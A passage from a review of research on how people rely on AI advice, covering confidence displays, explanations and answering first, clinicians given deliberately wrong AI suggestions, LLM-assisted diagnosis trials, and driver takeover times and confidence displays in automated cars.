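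Showing the bands lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. The drop isn't a failure in itself, because a planner who learns that a forecast is uncertain should sometimes feel less sure. But many participants misread the bands, and their confidence had no detectable link with how well they answered the staffing questions. The bands seem to have made them less sure in general, rather than more cautious on the days that called for it.

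With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. The researchers also drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, so the experiment didn't test whether a real forecasting model would have produced accurate ones. The results show that professional shift planners can misread a common type of chart even when an explanation is one click away.

### Confidence compared with explanations

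Explanations are the main alternative to confidence displays. In principle, they let people check an answer themselves instead of relying on the AI's estimate of whether it is right. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations but were no improvement over showing its confidence alone.

Cohen and colleagues found something similar in a small experiment in which 27 people worked on pattern puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy didn't.

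On the logic questions, by contrast, people who read a language model's explanations scored 72.5%, well above both those who saw probabilities and the AI's own 60% (see the earlier table). They followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, probably because a reader can compare a written argument with the text of a question line by line. That is much harder to do with a written description of a visual pattern. Even so, this group left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

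No group answered the logic questions without AI, so the experiment couldn't test whether the explanations produced complementarity. The paper also reports identical test statistics for differences in accuracy and differences in correcting errors, which suggests that one was copied by mistake. Each group had only 20 people, so such a large effect needs repeating.

Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. Rollwagen and colleagues gave participants suggested changes to a shift plan, with and without reasons, and tracked where they looked using eye-tracking glasses. With reasons, participants spent 24% of their time looking at the suggestions, up from 19%, and 65% looking at the plan itself, down from 73%. They accepted about four and a half of the six suggestions either way. The researchers didn't classify the suggestions as good or bad, so the experiment can't show whether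 looking less at the plan led to worse decisions.

Newer pooled results are somewhat more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that generative AI gave people a larger gain over working alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations. The experiments differed in other ways, so this association does not prove that the explanations caused the larger gain. The same caution applies to Berger and colleagues' finding that explanations were associated with better results only where people received feedback.

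### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, researchers' term for methods that interrupt quick acceptance. People then have their own answer to compare with the AI's, as in the Swedish screening trial, but they may be reluctant to change it.

The 27 participants in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues showed signs of that reluctance. Before they saw the AI's answer, the researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Someone who believed this and always followed the AI could have expected to score about 76%, but the participants scored only 49.8%. The odds that they would switch to a conflicting AI answer fell by 42% for each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale.

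In the later puzzle experiment, people saw the AI's answer from the start, and every group with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, close to the AI's own 60%. Comparing the two experiments does not establish that answering first made people stick to their own answers, because the experiments used different participants and selections of puzzles, and only the first quoted the AI's past accuracy. A fair test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the same advice.

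Most research on appropriate reliance doesn't make that comparison. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with more than one step, usually to see whether the advice changed someone's mind. This is a sensible way to measure reliance, but it may itself change how people use advice, so the results might not carry over to a program that shows its answer at once.

### When people let an AI act alone

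In all the experiments above, people saw the AI's answer before deciding what to do with it. When people delegate, they let the AI act before they see its answer, so they have to judge the AI in general instead of its answer in a particular case. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of decision in two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and chose their AI partners from 16 systems.

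In the first part of each round, a moderator read clues that became gradually easier, and any person or AI could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points. Interrupting with a wrong one lost the team five points and its chance to answer that question. A team could mute an AI partner for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after its AI interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the answer was Christ.

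Teams muted an AI more often if it had recently been inaccurate, and on topics such as music and spatial reasoning where the systems were weak. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. The teams gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. Only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost points. The 18% that came too early were off by more, an average of about ten questions. (The paper also says that the average decision came 3.4 questions early, which can't be right if these figures are.)

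In the second part, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs with their confidence and explanations, and chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Even someone who always knew which AI to follow would have scored only 77.6%, so this is a clear case of complementarity.

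The AIs' confidence contributed little to that success. An observer who watched recordings of the games attributed 54.8% of the teams' answer changes to the AIs agreeing, 35.0% to something the team knew about the subject, and only 2.2% to the confidence scores. Only about half of the changes attributed to confidence scores led to a right answer. When people and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers worked little better than chance.

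Agreement could mislead the teams too. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time. But teams got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, and the share of these cases in which they picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Players could see which AIs had been right as they went along, so this improvement fits the idea that feedback matters, although the tournaments had no comparison group without feedback.

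The tournament conditions were unusually favourable. The question writers looked for questions that were hard for people and AI in different ways, and the players were experts who very much wanted to win. Gor and colleagues also didn't assign confidence scores or explanations at random, so they can't say how much either one changed the results.

Dividing a task between people and AI in advance may also help them get better results. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, and their average advantage over the better of the person or AI working alone (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results by both measures, but the researchers warn that other features of those experiments could explain this.

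### Paid volunteers and artificial error rates

The people in these experiments are often unlike those who would use the AI at work. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and seven of the papers used a simulated AI. Villavicencio and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour for about 24 minutes and excluded anyone with a medical job so that people wouldn't rely on their own knowledge. A doctor has that knowledge, more time to get used to the software and responsibility for what happens to the patient. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through crowdwork websites gained less from generative AI than other participants did, so experiments that recruit this way may understate how much AI helps other people.

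Researchers also include many wrong answers so that they have enough errors to study, and this can change which display looks best. In the medical experiment, where half the AI's answers were wrong, shading words didn't improve accuracy. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates, those who saw shaded words would have got about 86% right, compared with 81% for those who saw no uncertainty information. They would have done better because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Always following it would have scored 95%. But real users would probably not agree at the same rates, because they would have less reason to check an AI that made one mistake in twenty answers than one that made ten.

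## Experiments with clinicians on prepared cases

To study how clinicians use AI, researchers usually give them old mammograms, videos or patient records to judge, with or without AI advice. The researchers already know the right answers, and because no patient depends on the result, they can make some of the advice wrong on purpose.

The comparison determines what such an experiment can show. Comparing doctors who have an AI with doctors who don't measures how much the AI helps. If both groups get advice and only one group's advice contains errors, the difference measures the effect of the errors, but it doesn't show whether either group did better or worse than doctors without AI would have. If the same doctors judge each case alone and then again with advice, some of the change may come from looking at the case a second time.

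### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

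| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The inexperienced ones did worse, and they also got about one in five ratings wrong when the suggestion was right, so they weren't simply copying it. If their accuracy rates for right and wrong suggestions held across all 50 mammograms, they rated about 65% correctly, while copying every suggestion would have scored 76%.

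The radiologists saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without the AI. Some of those 12 may have been harder than the rest, although that could hardly explain a gap of 60 percentage points. The simulated AI is a more serious limitation, because real software tends to fail on particular kinds of image. A radiologist who works with real software for months may learn which kinds, but she can't learn them in a single session from errors that researchers placed by hand.

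### Radiologists shown an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists an AI's probabilities for possible findings on chest X-rays. Unlike a suggested rating, these show how sure the AI is. The radiologists also gave probabilities, so the researchers could compare how much the radiologists changed their estimates after seeing the AI's with how much an ideal user would have changed them.

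The ideal user has to work out how far to move toward the AI's estimate. Suppose half the patients in a group have pneumonia. A radiologist puts one patient's chance at 20%, and the AI puts it at 80%. If the two relied on unrelated evidence of equal strength, the evidence would cancel out, and she should move to 50%. If she gave the AI's evidence only half the weight of her own, she would move only to 33%.

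Now suppose her estimate and the AI's are both 80%. If they rest on unrelated evidence, together they justify 94%. But if the AI's estimate is based only on the shadow she has already noticed, it adds nothing and she should stay at 80%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and didn't allow for the overlap between the two. The first mistake makes people adjust their judgments too little and the second can make them adjust too much, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would not correct both. The AI's probabilities did not consistently improve the radiologists' diagnoses, whereas the patient's clinical history did.

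The researchers then calculated that, given how these radiologists behaved, the best way to divide the work was to send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. This is a form of deferral, so nobody would check the cases that the AI decided. But if practice or a better display helped radiologists use the probabilities well, assistance could again be the better choice.

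### Language models and diagnosis

Chatbots have made it possible to test AI support for diagnosis from a patient's whole history, which is more open-ended than reading an X-ray. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

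For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave points for every part, so the score reflects more than whether the final diagnosis was correct. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial showed no clear improvement with GPT-4.

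GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without AI, with a wide interval of 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined its prompt, while 29 of the 50 physicians used chatbots less than once a month or had hardly ever tried one. The scoring also rewarded thorough lists, which a chatbot can write in seconds but a doctor with about nine minutes per case may cut short. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but the trial was an early sign that doctors given an AI that outperforms them don't necessarily match its performance.

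Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. The pooled laboratory experiments showed the same pattern of uplift without complementarity.

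The order may still affect how doctors use the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. This alone doesn't show which order is better, because physicians who defer more also follow more wrong advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how physicians responded to right and wrong advice from a language model. Forty-six physicians gave 736 answers alone and again with the model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and the model was right, and kept the right answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong. Their accuracy rose because the model was right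 in more of these disagreements than they were, so the same behaviour with a weaker model could have lowered it.

### Deliberate errors in a chatbot's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether wrong advice from a chatbot would mislead doctors trained to use chatbots critically. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each one. The researchers gave half the doctors error-free recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

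| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three, where the doctors' reasoning scores would have been about 23 points lower, at roughly 62%. That is a large loss, but a score of 62% would also mean that the doctors didn't accept every error.

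Every participant had taken the training, so the trial shows that training did not remove the problem, but not whether it reduced the problem. The trial also had no group working without AI. The doctors who did better received error-free advice, which no real system can guarantee, so the 14-point difference measures the effect of the errors, not the effect of using ChatGPT.

### A benchmark figure and a traffic light

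One possible remedy is to show doctors how far to trust each recommendation. The clinicians interviewed for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* stressed that the model should be able to indicate when it is uncertain, because this would probably have affected how much they trusted its suggestions.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to one of two versions of a task. All the doctors judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues about how reliable they were.

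The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which appeared at the top of the panel and was the same for every case. The second was specific to the case, and combined a number with a coloured light. The trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, sets out how the light worked:

1. The researchers generated every recommendation in advance, so that all the doctors saw the same text.
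2. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
3. The researchers averaged the three ratings.
4. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models were 100% confident.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy was 85%. Ratings of 95%, 80% and 65% average 80%, so the doctor would see a red light. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% average 90%, so the light would be orange. The light was not a fully independent check, because GPT-5.1, the model behind ChatGPT-5.1, was rating recommendations it had produced itself, except for the inserted errors.

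Qazi and colleagues found that doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The real effect could therefore be almost negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Still, most of the confidence displays in the laboratory experiments did not improve people's decisions, so a measurable gain among doctors is encouraging.

The trial can't show which cue produced the gain, because the doctors saw either both or neither. The benchmark figure may have made them warier of every recommendation, or the light may have directed their attention to the weak ones. A light of any colour may also have made them slow down. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group with no cues, one for each cue alone and one with both. A fifth group could see lights in random colours, which would remind doctors to be careful but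 give no information about the case. Dividing 72 doctors among five groups would leave only 14 or 15 in each, so such a trial would have to be much larger.

The light may have helped more than the benchmark figure. The figure described ChatGPT's unaltered answers, but the researchers had made half of the answers in the trial wrong, so a doctor who took a high benchmark score at face value would have trusted the recommendations too much. But a doctor who had assumed ChatGPT was almost never wrong might have become more careful after seeing any figure below 100%.

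The light's task may also have been easier than it would be in a hospital. A model that reads a recommendation with an inserted error can compare it with the answer the model would have given. When the error is the model's own, the model may well rate it with high confidence, and the other two models may make the same error. All three would then give high ratings to a wrong diagnosis.

Half the advice was wrong, as in the laboratory experiment with shaded words, which is far more than doctors would accept from an AI they used every day. The invented examples below all produce about the same average gain in the trial, but different gains when only 5% of the recommendations are wrong.

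| Effect of the cues when the advice is wrong | Effect when the advice is right | Average effect with 50% errors | Average effect with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 points | +5 points | +7.5 points | +5.3 points |
| +15 points | None | +7.5 points | +0.8 points |
| +20 points | −5 points | +7.5 points | −3.8 points |

In the last row, the cues make doctors reject some good advice. This hardly matters when half the advice is bad, but it outweighs the cues' benefit when bad advice is rare.

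A red light would also be less likely to mark a real error if the AI made fewer errors. Suppose it appears for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong, 40 of every 45 red lights would mark a real error. With an error rate of 5%, 100 recommendations would produce about 13 or 14 red lights, and only four would mark errors. Doctors who keep finding nothing wrong may stop paying attention to the lights.

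### How advice changes clinicians' own confidence

AI advice can change how sure a clinician feels without changing the diagnosis. This can still affect the patient's care, because a confident doctor is more likely to go ahead without ordering another test or asking a colleague.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) studied ten trainee radiologists in Romania. The trainees rated 223 breasts on the BI-RADS scale and gave their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with their own earlier ratings and the output of a commercial AI program, and could change either figure. They changed the BI-RADS rating in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. In about 15% of readings, they changed only their confidence. Overall, confidence rose more often than it fell.

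The trainees' revised ratings were closer to those of two experts. Of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for BI-RADS 4 or 5, the trainees identified 72.0% at first and 82.3% with the AI. The comparison was with expert opinion, not biopsy results. There was also no second reading without AI, so Cîrlig and colleagues could not tell how much the trainees would have changed their ratings just by looking again. But showing the trainees their first ratings may have made them reluctant to change them.

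An earlier experiment, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), compared changes in confidence with whether the diagnosis was right. In it, 22 endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. An AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay. The endoscopists rated their confidence from 0 to 9, and the table shows the results when they changed their diagnosis.

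| Change of diagnosis with AI | Number of changes | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 91 | 3.44 | 4.23 |
| From right to wrong | 31 | 2.80 | 3.77 |

Their average confidence rose about as much when they switched to a wrong diagnosis as when they switched to a right one. The rise for wrong diagnoses wasn't statistically significant and could be chance, since there were only 31 of them. But there is no sign that confidence rose mainly when the new diagnosis was right.

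By the paper's counts, the endoscopists were right in 69% of 1,034 decisions without AI and in 74% with it, while the AI's prediction was right in 85%. In another part of the experiment, endoscopists watched the videos first with AI and then without it. Their confidence fell when the overlay disappeared, but their accuracy didn't, perhaps because they remembered some of what the AI had marked.

The overlay also sometimes flickered on and off, which unintentionally signaled the AI's uncertainty. It was steady in 82.2% of the cases in which endoscopists corrected a mistake, but in only 37.5% of those in which they changed a right answer to a wrong one. A display could turn that flicker into an explicit warning. Roser and colleagues did not test whether showing the AI's confidence would help, but they suggest doing so.

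Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* that clinicians were highly confident even when the software was wrong. Their software underlined behaviour relevant to autism in children's records and suggested a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each judged two cases with the software and two without it. They were right in 57% of cases with it and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet they tended to be more confident when they used it.

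The preprint also reports that when the program was wrong, trainees got none of the cases right, while fully trained clinicians got two-thirds right. Judging from the percentages, the trainees' result is based on only four decisions, so on its own it is weak evidence that trainees are more vulnerable to the program's errors. It does agree with what Dratsch and colleagues found about inexperienced radiologists.

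### Consultations with simulated patients

In a written case, the doctor gets all the relevant facts. In a real consultation, she has to decide what to ask, so an AI can influence her questions as well as her diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (September 2026) tested an AI assistant with 13 family doctors in Madrid. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients, played by a language model from prepared case descriptions. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, the assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out.

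The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses for each patient. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, their list included the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis on the list was also correct more often with the assistant, by 9.2 points, but this gain could have been due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

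At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant and supplied the software licence. The researchers reduced the scope for bias by using graders who didn't know which consultations had included AI, and by publishing their data and code. But the comparison favoured the assistant because doctors without it couldn't look anything up, whereas a family doctor can normally consult a guideline or ask a colleague. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases, so the gain in an ordinary surgery would probably be smaller.

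Accuracy was about 44 points higher with the assistant on the hardest quarter of cases, and about 8 points lower on the easiest quarter. The way the researchers defined a hard case, as one that doctors without the assistant often got wrong, may exaggerate this contrast. If those doctors were merely unlucky on a case, it would look harder than it was, and the assistant would seem to have helped more than it did. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the result as an idea for further research.

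The study's test of overreliance had a control that the other experiments lacked. In some consultations, the assistant produced suggestions that doctors couldn't see. When its leading suggestion was wrong and visible, doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, they still did so in 19 of 47 (40%), because the symptoms that misled the software also misled them. At that rate, doctors would have made about 21 of the 29 mistakes anyway. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37, so the study was too small to establish whether seeing the suggestions caused any extra mistakes.

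## Driving simulator and test-track experiments

The doctors who diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes had about 12 minutes to weigh the advice on each one, but a driver whose car is heading for an obstacle has only a few seconds. At 120 km/h, the car travels 33 metres every second. A doctor also usually looks at a suggestion before deciding what to do with it, whereas a driver has to supervise the car continuously and may be looking at her phone when the car gets into difficulty.

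### How researchers measure a takeover

A takeover is the switch from automated to manual driving. At Level 3 it usually begins with a takeover request, which is a sound, message or vibration that signals the driver to take control. At Level 2 there may be no request, so researchers start timing when the danger appears. They can record when the driver looks up at the road, when her hands reach the wheel and when she starts to steer or brake.

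Most studies report the last of these, the takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) explain in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that researchers generally detect it when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. They prefer this measure because reaching for the wheel is partly a reflex and takes about the same time whatever the situation.

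Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h issues a takeover request when it is seven seconds, or 233 metres, from a stopped lorry. If the driver starts to steer after 2.7 seconds, the car has covered 90 metres and has 143 metres left.

A driver can react quickly but badly, so researchers also measure how sharply the car swerves or brakes and how well it keeps its lane. Another common measure is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, so a car 30 metres away and closing at 15 metres per second has two seconds left. The lowest value during the manoeuvre shows how close the driver came to a crash. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover quality and no agreed standard, which makes experiments hard to compare.

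Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table shows differences between conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
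|---|---|
| More time before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Driver doing a visual task with her hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound instead of a visual message only | −1.41 s |

(The last figure comes from five or fewer studies.) Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean that they couldn't have reacted faster. Short takeover times aren't always good either. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving...*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter times were associated with harsher braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This may be partly because emergencies leave drivers little time or room.

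Drivers took control a second faster the second time, probably because they expected the request. On the road, a takeover may be a driver's first in months, so experiments that average several takeovers from one session are likely to underestimate how long drivers need. Averages also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Carmakers therefore need to allow far more time than the average takeover takes. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time between request and danger was about six seconds longer than the typical takeover time.

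### Displays of the car's confidence

DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 people to recognise situations in which an automated car would predictably fail. The participants put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in those situations than when the failure was unpredictable. A confidence display could similarly warn drivers about problems that the software can detect but they can't.

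In a driving simulator, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a schematic face with an uncertain expression, which appeared on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. Participants did other tasks while the car drove. When the automation failed, those shown the face kept a longer time to collision than those who weren't. They were also more aware of the situation and of the system's fallibility, yet they trusted the automation more.

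In another 2013 experiment, Helldin and colleagues continuously displayed the car's uncertainty with seven bars on the instrument panel. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with the bars could look away from the road for longer than drivers without them, and still took over faster. This is a good use of attention if the bars are accurate, but if they still show low uncertainty just before a failure, they encourage drivers to look away when they most need to watch the road.

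Kunze and colleagues tested a continuous display with 34 people in a simulator. The car drove along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the participants searched for targets on a tablet. The drive included four densities of fog, which would interfere with a real car's sensors. For one group, the instrument panel showed an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The panel also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up. At the end of the drive, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane, and both groups received a takeover request seven seconds before they would have hit it.

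| | Takeover request only | Takeover request and heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |

The difference in reaction time could be due to chance, but the drivers with the display kept a larger safety margin and swerved less sharply, so they were probably better prepared. When the thick fog came, they increased the share of time they looked at the road by about 22 percentage points and looked at the tablet less. The other group hardly changed its behaviour, although it could see the same fog.

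The display also took up attention. Drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request. They completed fewer searches than the other group even in clear air, and reported more effort. In a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), Kunze attributed the extra effort to more frequent glances, then explored displays that drivers can see from the corner of the eye. An ambient light is one option. In *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers’ Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload*, Figalová, Chuang and colleagues report this result for drivers of Level 3 cars.

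The heartbeat experiment tested the display under favourable conditions. The researchers based the heart rate on the simulated visibility rather than on a real driving system's estimate of its own reliability. The only failure came when the rate was at its highest, so drivers never saw the display wrongly indicate high confidence.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 drivers on a test track in a car that drove almost perfectly. The participants and researchers all worked for Volvo Cars. For 30 minutes, the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance without help. Then the vehicle in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, which was about three seconds ahead of the participant's car.

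In the first of three experiments, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them no reminders. At some point in the half hour, 11 of them took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment but not in the other two, where the driver had to act.

| Preparation | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
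|---|---|---|
| Written instructions and attention reminders | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Classroom training and attention reminders | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Classroom training, attention reminders and hands-on-wheel reminders | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. The training included videos of the risks and explained that the car could not detect objects on the road. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to act. Across both experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't.

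Watching the drivers' eyes would not have solved this problem, because the reminders already got drivers to look at the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for those without. All five drivers who crashed after written instructions were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. A camera can detect that a driver has looked away for 3.4 seconds, which set off a reminder in this study, but not that she is looking at a garbage bag and expecting the car to steer around it. By the time she realises that it won't, most of her three seconds may have gone. Having hands on the wheel didn't prevent crashes either, since seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the last group had their hands there 15 seconds before impact.

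Attention still mattered. Of the trained drivers who crashed, 38% glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. But most of those who crashed had not glanced away in that time, so watching the road was not enough. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a recent simulator study, supports this. Drivers responded to hazards later with Level 2 automation than when driving manually, but there was little sign that they took longer to first look at them.

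The 28% crash rate across the two experiments is not an estimate for real roads. Victor and colleagues had no manual-driving group, so their results don't show how many drivers would have hit the obstacle without automation. Some participants said hitting it probably wouldn't have been dangerous in a controlled test, and two of the first five who crashed had decided not to intervene. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, when those who had done nothing might naturally explain their inaction by saying they trusted the car.

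### A continuous display or a single warning

A warning can correct drivers' expectation that the car will act. In related test-track experiments, a notable number of drivers crashed after a period of highly reliable assisted driving, but none did when an automated system issued a takeover request before the same event. A real car could issue that request only if it detected the danger in time.

A confidence display has the same weakness. A car can lower its stated confidence when it measures fog, a known cause of sensor trouble. But software that mistakes a garbage bag for empty road may report high confidence, and then neither the display nor the warning will help. The display might even make things worse if drivers look away when the reading is high. A picture of the objects the car has detected could be more useful in such cases, because a driver might notice that the bag is missing.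 She would still have to look down at the picture and back up at the road within a few seconds.

Where the car can detect a problem, a warning needs a threshold, unlike a continuous display. If the designer sets the threshold low, the driver gets many false alarms. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in once in 100 hours and gives one unnecessary warning every five hours. The driver will hear 20 false warnings for every real one, and may get used to ignoring them. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may also mistake very early requests to step in for false alarms and fail to respond.

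A continuous display has no threshold, so the driver has to keep checking it and decide when the displayed confidence is low enough to matter. Kunze and colleagues cite research in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. Their own display flashed red to draw attention to increases in uncertainty, which made it partly a warning.

Their experiment also can't show that a display could replace a warning, because both groups received the takeover request. It supports using a display for conditions that get worse over minutes, such as fog, together with a warning for the moment when the driver must act.

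### Months without a failure

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used real cars. Liang and colleagues compared those results with 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers may have been trained staff who were already watching the road, so the comparison doesn't prove that simulators make drivers slower. In some simulator studies, people drove worse just after using automation, but Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues say in *Automation Aftereffects* that it is unknown how far those findings apply to real driving.

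The short length of the experiments is a bigger problem for designers of confidence displays. Kunze and colleagues staged a failure after 20 minutes, and Victor and colleagues after 30, too soon for drivers to form the habits that come with months of use. Over that time, drivers could start to watch less closely, or they could learn where the system has trouble.

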